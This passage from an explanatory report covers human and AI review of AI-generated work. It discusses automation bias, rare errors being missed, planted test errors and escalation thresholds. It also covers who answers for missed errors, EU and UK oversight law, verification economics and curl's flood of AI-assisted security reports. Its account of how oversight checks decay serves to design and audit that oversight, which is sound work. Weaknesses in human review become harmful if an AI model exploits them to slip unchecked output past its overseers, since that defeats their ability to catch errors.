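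Time pressure also makes review worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. The examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it, can affect reviewers who aren't tired. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI-suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they thought well of AI. A review tool that lets people approve with one click but requires a written explanation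 for every rejection therefore probably makes the bias worse.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the answers. This suggests the risk may be lower for a company whose reviewers maintain the code they check than for one that pays outsiders by the item.

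Even a fresh and sceptical reviewer tends to miss things that rarely occur. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that those searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. The miss rate was 30% in daily work, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and much lower for the same cancers in the later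 session.

Both the overall error rate and the frequency of each kind of error matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the running example, the 2% base rate could include a kind of error that each reviewer sees once a year.

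Psychologists disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people sometimes get into the habit of pressing "nothing there" too quickly. But all of this work concerns pictures. Someone reviewing a code change has to reason about what the code does, and can't learn to spot errors by sight because they don't look alike. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller in code review.

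### When the AI reviewer improves

A better AI reviewer leaves fewer errors for the person behind it to find, and its good record gives that person more reason to trust it. Suppose people in the running example read everything the AI passes, at 12 minutes each, and the AI's catch rate improves:

| AI catch rate | Bad outputs among those passed | Hours of reading per bad output | Misses if people catch 70% | Misses if people catch 40% |
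|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30 | 62 | 9 | 18 |
| 95% | 10 | 186 | 3 | 6 |
| 99% | 2 | 931 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With the original AI reviewer, a full-time reader sees a bad output about every week and a half. If the AI reviewer caught 99% of bad outputs, the reader would see one about every 23 weeks, and it is hard to see how anyone could stay alert for that long.

However, the overall result can improve even when human reviewers get worse. If the AI catches 95% of errors instead of 85%, and people catch 40% of the remainder instead of 70%, weekly misses still fall from nine to six. The total would rise only if people caught fewer than one in ten of the errors that reached them. But the human check becomes much worse value, because each error that people catch now costs about $46,600 instead of $8,900. The company may do better to stop reading most of the outputs the AI passes than to pay for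 closer attention. Bastani and Cachon, whom Naito cites, reach the related conclusion that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

People who check the AI's flags see errors often, since about one flag in four is right in the running example. Their problem is false alarms, which *Trusting the Tool* names as a common reason people disregard automation. An AI reviewer that raises fewer false alarms makes their job easier to do well.

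### Planting errors

The best-tested way to help reviewers catch rare errors is to plant known errors among the real items and tell reviewers immediately whether they found them. Airports already do this with software that adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners found more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at those that hadn't. Governments classify the performance data, so outsiders can't say much about how to run such a system well.

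Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. In one experiment with 32 students, adding 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary trials raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a measurable rise in false alarms.

When the researchers planted only one of the two target letters, students got no better at finding the other. Similarly, planting prices in the wrong currency might help reviewers find more currency errors but not missing permission checks. Planted targets helped even without feedback, apparently because students came to expect more targets. Feedback did seem to help them find the letter that the researchers planted less often.

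Planting at that rate is expensive when real errors are scarce. If the company in the running example added one planted item for every three of the 9,340 passed outputs, reviewing the planted items would cost about $62,300 a week. If the share of errors caught rose by 7.6 percentage points, reviewers would catch about two more of the 30 errors, at roughly $27,300 each. Among the 300 riskiest outputs, which contain 15 errors, the same planting rate would cost about $1,750 for each extra error caught. Planting therefore makes most sense in a queue where an escalation rule has already concentrated the errors. With far fewer planted items, the company could still measure how well reviewers are doing, but the experiments don't show whether that would keep them alert.

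Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with known cases inserted was no more sensitive than screening by two people. A company that tries planting items should tell its reviewers, and its software has to block every planted item from release, even if a reviewer approves it.

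### Limits, first judgements and breaks

A cap on items per hour keeps reviewers from rushing. Naito suggests that a company use its own records to plot workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals for each type of task, then set the cap below the point where errors start to rise. He hasn't tested this in an institution, but the patent research supports the idea that too little time makes review worse.

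Giving reviewers more time won't necessarily make them attentive. Becker and colleagues list a forced delay before answering among the failed remedies for missed rare targets. If each item needs 12 minutes and a reviewer has begun to clear 15 an hour, a cap can bring the pace back to five, but it can't make the reviewer read for all 12 minutes.

Having people judge an item before they see the AI's verdict directly addresses automation bias, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. The alternative is to help people resist a verdict they have already seen, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) found this difficult when people knew the AI was usually right. Judging first costs more because the person has to do the whole check without the AI's findings. As in an audit, the company also has to mix flagged outputs with passed ones so that reviewers can't infer the verdict from the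 queue. Judging first also doesn't change how rarely some errors occur.

The evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks is weaker. The testers' decline over a session and the research on mind wandering suggest that breaks might help, but neither experiment moved people between tasks. A company could check whether its reviewers catch fewer planted errors in the last hour of a shift than in the first. If they don't, rotating them is unlikely to help much.

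Bonuses for finding rare, serious errors might help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although how often a target appeared affected people more than its reward did.

### Dropping checks that never change anything

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 requests a day, one of which is bad, and 80 of them are of types that nobody has rejected in six months. If those 80 really are harmless, removing them from the queue raises the share of bad requests from 1% to 5% and gives the reviewer five times as long for each remaining request. These figures are calculated rather than measured in a trial, but unlike the other remedies, removing requests saves money from the start.

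When a reviewer approves every request of a certain type, the log doesn't show whether the check is unnecessary or the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Before dropping that type from review, somebody has to read a random sample closely. Finding no errors in 300 requests may be enough to stop reviewing requests to run a code formatter, but not requests to send payments.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer read. If a company doesn't choose, some changes will still go unread, and they may just be those that arrived when the reviewers were busy.

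### Whether mandatory review can last

Naito doubts that repairs like these are enough. He argues that mandatory human review becomes a formality when a person or organisation must answer for errors, reviewers' time grows slowly, and anyone can easily submit more work. Once the work keeps exceeding the time available, reviewers continue approving at the usual pace, so nothing seems to have changed from outside. Patent offices and academic journals meet these conditions. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

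His argument starts from a simple limit. If $V$ is the number of items, $L$ the time each needs and $C$ the time reviewers have, real review requires

$$V \times L \leq C$$

If the work grows by a fraction $g$ each year and capacity stays the same, multiplying capacity by $k$ postpones overload by

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years}$$

If volume grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers is enough to keep up for 2.6 years, and cutting each check from 12 minutes to 4 is enough for about 4.2 years. But volume at the software company tripled in little more than a year, and at that rate the faster check would be enough for only about one year.

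Naito would therefore limit what enters the queue. Each verified person could submit a certain number of items, reviewers would work a fixed number of hours, and any items beyond that capacity would wait or face extra hurdles. In his simulations, combining these limits with a score for how much work each item demands postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. He assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, so the three-year figure illustrates his argument and isn't a forecast.

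Most companies don't meet Naito's third condition, because they control how much their own AI systems produce. The software company chose its target and paid for the tools. It could also have set a target for review, or slowed its agents when reviewers fell behind. Naito excludes workplaces such as hospitals, where the number of patients limits the volume.

His objection to AI review is also too strong for many companies. He argues that AI checks don't solve the problem, because a person who must answer for the result has to verify the AI too. But that person can audit a random sample, which needn't grow with the number of outputs. A sample of 300 measures the error rate about as precisely for a million outputs as for ten thousand. At the same error rate, more outputs still mean more errors, and a sample won't satisfy a law that requires a person to examine each decision.

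Naito replies that the absolute number of failures is what matters in high-stakes fields. If AI triples the applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. This is right, but it leaves out whatever good the additional approvals do. His case is strongest for an institution that must have a person review everything and can't turn submissions away. A company that can skip human review for some submissions or turn some away still has good reason to fix its review process.

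### Where the next reviewers come from

Repair takes experienced people, and companies may be training fewer of them. Tate and Yang describe overloaded experts whose junior colleagues are losing their jobs or never getting hired. One senior manager told them of a plan to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. When experts resign, their replacements may be junior staff who are more willing to trust AI content and approve it quickly. The GitHub data on who acts on AI comments are consistent with this concern.

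Research from 2025 and 2026 points in the same direction but is not conclusive. He and colleagues cite two studies. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found that AI's extra output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) found that the ability to check AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent work in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

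None of this evidence shows how fast a reviewer's skill fades. A 28-month study of developers by He and colleagues measured their output, not their judgement. The loss could also be smaller than it seems if new staff learn to review by working with AI from the start.

A company can work out how many learners it needs. Suppose it employs fifty reviewers, five leave each year, and a newcomer takes five years to become good at the job. It then needs about 25 people in training at any time, even if AI could do all their present work more cheaply. Their wages are part of the cost of human review, though they will probably appear in another budget. Learners also need practice forming their own views, so having them judge outputs before seeing the AI's verdict may be worth the extra time even if it catches few additional errors.

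### Warning signs in the logs

A manager can find early signs of inattention in records that most review tools already keep. Each has a harmless explanation to rule out first:

| Sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Silent approvals per person rise while written comments stay flat | The new items are simpler |
| Long items get approved as fast as short ones | People read them outside the review tool |
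| Rejections decline during a shift | Riskier items arrive in the morning |
| People almost never overrule the AI | The AI has improved |
| A few people do most of the commenting | They own the systems that are changing |

Shorter waiting times can also be a warning that human reviewers are commenting on fewer changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the time that the slowest tenth of changes took to finish peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because fewer changes received a written human comment. For changes that did receive one, the figure was still around 73 hours in 2026, above its earlier level of about 63.

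These measures are reliable only while nobody is trying to improve the numbers. If a manager rewards written comments, reviewers will write more of them, even when they have nothing to add. Planted errors are harder to game, and a small number can reveal a large drop in a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors would find 10 or fewer out of 20 planted errors only about 5% of the time. If the catch rate fell to 40%, that would happen about 87% of the time.

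## Assigning responsibility for a missed error

A reviewer who approves a bad output near the end of a long shift is easy to blame because their name is beside the approval in the log, whether or not they had a real chance of catching the error. Working out who was responsible means separating four things: checking the output, having the power to stop it, answering for the result, and paying for the harm.

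An AI reviewer can check the work, and in Claude Code's auto mode it can also stop the action, but it can't be held accountable for the result or pay for any harm. A human reviewer also checks the work, but may only be able to comment on it while somebody else decides whether to release it. The manager who set the escalation threshold decides which outputs people read, but may never see one. The company usually pays for the harm, because in most legal systems an employer is liable for harm that its employees cause by mistake at work, but if nobody compensates the customer, the customer bears the loss.

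### One bad payment

Suppose the AI system in the running example prepares a $50,000 payment to a supplier, using bank details from a fraudulent email. The AI reviewer passes it with a risk score of 1%. The manager has set the software to send anything scored above 2.9% to a person, so nobody checks the payment and the money is lost.

The 2.9% threshold was right for errors that cost $1,000. For a $50,000 error, with the same $20 check and 70% catch rate, it should have been

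$$p^* = \frac{20}{0.70 \times 50{,}000} \approx 0.06\%$$

A person should therefore have read this payment, and it was the manager's job to arrange that. If the details were different, somebody else might have been better placed to prevent the loss:

| What happened to the payment | Who could most easily have prevented the loss |
|---|---|
| It scored 1%, below the 2.9% threshold, and nobody read it | The manager who set the threshold |
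| It scored 4%, and a reviewer with 12 minutes and the supplier's real bank details approved it | The human reviewer |
| It scored 4%, and a reviewer with three minutes and no bank details approved it | The manager who set the workload and chose what reviewers see |
| A reviewer objected, but the payment went out anyway | Whoever decided that reviewers could only comment |
| It scored 0.01% because the AI reviewer had no access to supplier records | Whoever set up the AI reviewer |

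An ordinary log would contain the same entry for the second and third rows, an approval with the reviewer's name. Even the second row doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, because the example's reviewers catch 70% of errors. A person who works as well as the company expects still misses 30%.

Even a well-chosen threshold lets some errors through. If people read all 467 payments that the AI passes each week, about 0.45 bad ones still go out weekly, or roughly 23 a year, at a cost of about $1.2 million. Whoever approved the design accepted those losses, knowingly or not.

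### The moral crumple zone

People near an accident often get the blame for a design they didn't choose. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. But here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much of it. No instrument showed them the water level directly, so they had to judge it from a tank whose reading was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Early headlines blamed the accident on human error.

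Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, while its display suggested that it hadn't delivered the dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of work. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the cause. She also contrasts the Therac-25 technicians, who couldn't tell that anything was wrong, with the Three Mile Island operators, who could tell but lacked the information or authority to fix it. A reviewer who doubts a report but has three minutes and no access to its sources is in much the same position as the Three Mile Island operators.

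Sometimes the operator is also at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Elish notes that the car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and that the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software was driving. Investigators later found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber settled with the victim's family and prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

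Elish's work shows that rules can assign responsibility before an accident happens. American aviation law, for example, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flight the autopilot controls. Elish studied public perceptions of blame in a few famous accidents, so her work doesn't show how often companies blame reviewers unfairly.

### Rules that require a human check

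In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two problems. The policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which most of the evidence contradicts. They also make a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt, and when it fails, agency leaders can blame the frontline worker who was supposed to correct it. For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work.

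Green would put the burden on the institution instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

A private company has no equivalent of the public vote, but it can still require evidence. Before counting a human reviewer as a safeguard, it could plant errors in a realistic workload and measure how many the reviewer catches. The testers in Anthropic's study, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, would have failed any reasonable version of that test. Green's survey predates today's language models, and people do improve on an AI's decisions in some tasks. Under his proposal, an agency could still keep any human check it had shown to work.

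### Why someone still has to answer

Critics of human oversight still have to say whom a victim should turn to. A customer whose money has disappeared, for example, needs someone who is obliged to explain what happened and put it right. Elish herself calls it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

Accountability also gives a company a reason to prevent errors, if whoever controls the design of the review pays for them. Having people read the 467 payments costs $9,340 a week and stops about one bad payment. This prevents about $52,500 in losses a week, so the check saves the company money if the company bears those losses. If customers bear them, the company saves $9,340 a week by dropping the check.

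Holding the human reviewer accountable creates a much weaker incentive, because the reviewer can't repay $50,000, change the threshold or hire more colleagues. If the company punishes only misses, it makes sense for the reviewer to reject anything doubtful, which delays valid payments to suppliers.

It would make more sense to hold somebody senior accountable, though companies have little practice at this. The software developer Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, compares AI-written software with the textile industry, where factories took over from individual weavers the responsibility for replacing bad cloth. Ronacher thinks software may be heading the same way, but says it isn't clear how to move accountability upwards. One way would be to hold the manager who sets the threshold accountable for the errors it lets through. The comparison with textiles doesn't hold when nobody can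 replace what was lost, as with a leaked password or a patient's health.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides human oversight duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. These duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so they would not normally apply to a tool that reviews ordinary code changes.

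Article 14 is mostly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output when necessary. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, but two people must confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

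According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A reviewer who can only comment may not have the required authority. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the reviewer had the training or the power to stop anything.

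*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for placing the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias mainly on providers, even though the bias also depends on where and how people use the system. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time the reviewer has.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left their wording alone but postponed them:

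| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission can limit Article 14 for some products where another safety law protects people at least as well. That power doesn't cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

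The AI Act's new rules for December 2026 cover fabricated intimate images, child sexual abuse material and the marking of synthetic content, so they add no duty of human review. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, could matter more to whoever pays for a missed error. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective software will be able to claim from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss like the $50,000 payment. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court will presume a defect unless the maker proves otherwise.

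### When a human step counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must also offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

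In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for companies to avoid these rules by adding a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores predicting whether people would repay their debts, and banks used the scores when deciding on loans. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on a factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, points out that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the rule applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

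The same reasoning could apply to an AI reviewer. Suppose one recommends suspending 1,000 customer accounts and staff uphold 998 of the recommendations. A court might well find that the AI had made the decisions. The high approval rate wouldn't prove this, because the AI could have been right every time, but the company would need other evidence that its staff had really considered the cases, such as how long they took, what information they had and how many planted errors they caught.

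The AI regulation of 2026 didn't change Article 22. The Commission proposed new wording for it in a separate package in November 2025, so a company should check the current text before designing a process around it.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Whoever applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act sets no minimum review time or rejection rate, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The UK regulator had already warned, in 2020 guidance that Green quotes, against reviewers who merely rubber-stamp an automated result.

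British law is now more permissive than EU law about decisions that fail the test. A company can make most kinds of significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive information, such as health data.

### Two failures of sign-off

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research for a passenger who was suing the airline. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the cases. Schwartz had checked one of them by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and had accepted the answer that it was.

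After the airline said it couldn't find the cases, the judge ordered the lawyers to produce them. They filed text that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges falsely named as authors of the invented opinions.

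The fine went to the court rather than the airline, whose lawyers had spent time looking for cases that didn't exist. The passenger lost his case the same day because he had sued too late, not because of the citations.

A later court also sanctioned lawyers who hadn't used the AI themselves. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Only one of them had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, but the other two also had their names on the filings. The judge didn't sanction the firm itself.

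It was harder to say who was personally responsible for the faulty report, mentioned earlier, that Deloitte Australia sold to the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000. The report assessed a system for penalising jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The department accepted the report and published it in 2025. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed the invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

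Anyone who looked up the references could have found the problem, so two organisations either skipped that check or failed to act on it. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a GPT-4o system in preparing the report. The department said that the recommendations still stood. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and taxpayers bore the rest of the cost.

A lawyer who signs a filing already has a duty to verify its contents, so the New York judge didn't have to work out who should have checked the citations. A consultant's report carries the firm's name but doesn't usually create a similar personal duty. A client can add one to the contract, for example by requiring a named partner to certify that somebody has opened every reference and specifying the refund if the certification is false.

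Even then, the certificate is only as reliable as the check behind it. By Naito's reasoning, a partner who relies on an unverified AI reviewer certifies work that nobody has reviewed. It would be more honest for the person signing to state what they read, what they left to the AI, and how many errors the AI missed in the last audit.

### What each tier should record

A record made at the time lets an investigator distinguish the reviewer who had 12 minutes and the supplier's bank details from the one who had three minutes and no details. It should cover the manager's decisions as well as the reviewers', because otherwise an investigation will find evidence only about the people at the bottom:

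| | AI reviewer | Human reviewer | Manager who set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they saw | The exact input, including background material | The output, the evidence on screen, and whether the AI's verdict was visible | The audit results and the estimated cost of a miss |
| Version | The model and its instructions | The version of the output and of the review guidelines | The AI reviewer's version when the threshold was set |
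| Threshold | The risk score and the threshold at that moment | The rule that sent them the item | The number chosen and the misses expected from it |
| Time | When the check ran and how long it took | Minutes spent on the item and the number of items that day | How long the threshold applied and how many reviewer hours the company funded |
| Power to override | Who could lift a block or stop a passed item | Whether they could stop the release alone | Who could change the threshold or shut the system down |

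Software can fill in most of the first two columns. The manager has to write the third, but only when the threshold changes. The six months of record-keeping that Article 26 requires may be too short, since a security hole can stay hidden for years. A company would do better to keep the records for as long as someone could still bring a claim.

Timing human reviewers can also backfire if managers use the records to punish slow reading, because reviewers will then approve items faster. The company could allow access to the records only for investigations and audits, and tell reviewers so in advance.

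The person who sets a threshold should be responsible for the errors it misses. In the payments example, the manager would sign a statement that the design is expected to release about 23 bad payments a year. The manager is then responsible for having accepted that number, and has to find out why if 60 go out instead, even if the cause is a model update by the provider. The human reviewer is still responsible for approving an item unread when they had the time, information and authority to check it.

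The same manager should also be responsible for the cost of checking. A manager responsible only for misses has a strong incentive to send everything to people, which in the running example means paying $186,800 a week for them to read what the AI passed. If the manager is responsible only for the review budget, the incentive is to send people nothing.

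## Paying for review when no client pays for the result

A manager who is responsible for both missed errors and the cost of checking will choose the review design that costs the company least. This also suits the people who rely on the output, as long as the company suffers most of the damage from its errors. A client who buys a report can refuse to pay for a bad one, sue the company, or take the next job elsewhere, so the company loses money if it skips a check that mattered.

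Many people who depend on AI output have no such influence over whoever produced it. If a flaw in free software exposes someone's bank details, that person has probably never paid the volunteers who maintain it. A patient whose doctor relies on a mistaken study didn't hire the journal's reviewers, who usually work unpaid. If a criminal uses an AI system to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have been a customer of the system's developer.

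Paying clients aren't always well protected either, because they can't punish an error they don't notice. Deloitte Australia's client, for example, published a report with invented references. A long expert report is often what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after buying it.

### When the developer bears a quarter of the harm

Suppose each missed error in the running example does $20,000 of harm, but the developer bears only a quarter of it, or $5,000, through refunds and lost customers. Of the five designs compared earlier, the choice is between having the system redo whatever the AI flags and also having people read the rest:

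| Who reads the outputs that the AI passed | Weekly cost to the developer | Weekly cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $154,300 | $604,300 |
| People | $236,205 | $371,205 |

The developer saves $81,905 a week by leaving people out of the review, but the 21 errors they would have caught cost everyone else $315,000. Nobody has miscalculated, and the developer may have measured its catch rates perfectly.

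The same gap appears in the rule for sending an item to a person. If the developer bears a share $s$ of the harm, its threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{c}{h \times s \times M}$$

where $M$ now counts the harm to everyone and the other terms are as before. Counting all the harm, people should read any output with more than a 0.14% chance of a serious error. Counting a quarter of it, the threshold is 0.57%. The outputs that the AI passed have an error rate of 0.32%, so they fall between the two.

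The developer pays for human review only if it bears about 45% of the harm, because the review is worth paying for only when each miss costs the developer at least about $8,900. If people catch only 40% of what the AI missed, instead of 70%, the developer would have to bear about 78%. If each human check takes 4 minutes instead of 12 and catches as much, 15% is enough, and the developer in the example would pay for the check without outside pressure or any change in who bears the harm.

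The gap affects the AI reviewer much less. The reviewer costs about $25 for each error it stops, so a developer that bore only 1% of the harm would still run it. The checks most at risk of being cut are the slow, expensive ones that find the last few errors.

### Why unchecked work gets released

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this gap will widen across the economy. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computing power and accumulated knowledge keep pushing the first cost down. The second falls more slowly because people have limited time, and because the consequences of some work take months or years to appear. The two costs divide tasks into four groups, to which the authors give rather dramatic names:

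| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The problem is in the top right, where an agent can do a long job for almost nothing but an expert would need weeks to check the work. A firm that waits for the expert falls behind competitors that release the work unchecked. Those competitors keep the gain and pass much of the risk to others. Catalini and colleagues call this risk a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

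This is theory, and it doesn't show how many firms behave this way. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits their theory, but models may also have learned to do these things well first. The theory depends heavily on verification staying expensive. Where software can run a test or an AI reviewer can find the faults, the cost of verification may fall quickly too.

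In the running example, society could easily afford the human check, but the developer doesn't pay for it because most of the benefit goes to others. A company with plenty of qualified reviewers could make the same choice.

Companies face a smaller version of this problem internally. Fahn and Li argue that employers reward visible work, such as finished reports and slides, while checking remains slow and mostly invisible. An employee who produces twenty memos a month looks productive, but the colleague who finds that three of them are wrong may get no credit. Fahn and Li propose that catching subtle errors or challenging plausible but wrong conclusions should count toward promotion. Otherwise, they expect companies to split work into standard, easily checked pieces, leaving employees with narrower and duller jobs. They argue for this idea but do not test it. A company that tries it should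 count only errors serious enough to have blocked release, so that it doesn't reward reviewers for reporting trivial ones.

*AI Debt* (2026), a non-peer-reviewed preprint, proposes measuring time saved across a whole process instead of for one person. If a writer saves two hours by sending out an unchecked AI draft and three colleagues each spend an hour repairing it, the company loses an hour, but measuring only the writer's time would show a gain.

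### Free software and the flood of reports

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and printers all contain it, and the usual estimate is about thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed figures about the security reports that people send him.

In April 2019, the project began a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real security flaws. A separate charity-like programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,150 per vulnerability. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. That share fell below 5% in 2025, as people began sending in flaws that AI had invented.

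curl's bounty paid for finding flaws but not for checking the claims. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. Some of them had only about three hours a week to give to curl. If a report takes 3.5 hours of work in total and an hour is worth $100, each confirmed vulnerability costs the team about $2,300 in time when 15% of reports are real. At 5%, it costs $7,000, six times the average reward.

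Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Reports dropped at first, though he had also moved them to a different website at the same time, so it's hard to say how much of the drop was due to the money. Then they came back without any reward on offer:

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About one every 50 hours | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About one a day | 15% to 16% |
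| One week in October 2026 | About ten a day | Not yet known |

The April figures come from *Nödrop* (2026), a report in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen. It also lists 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, that had confirmed the same trend to Stenberg. The October figure is from Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

The reports had also changed. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring, and that recent reports were typically accurate, though far too long. But an accurate report takes more work to handle than a false one. *The pressure* describes him verifying the claim, writing a fix, working out when the flaw first appeared and drafting a public warning. He was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had begun to worry about his health.

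He can't simply stop reading. No law requires curl's developers to fix flaws, but some of them sell support contracts that promise secure releases. They also can't dismiss a minor vulnerability by refusing to list it in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, because someone else can appeal and have it listed.

#### Limits and outside help
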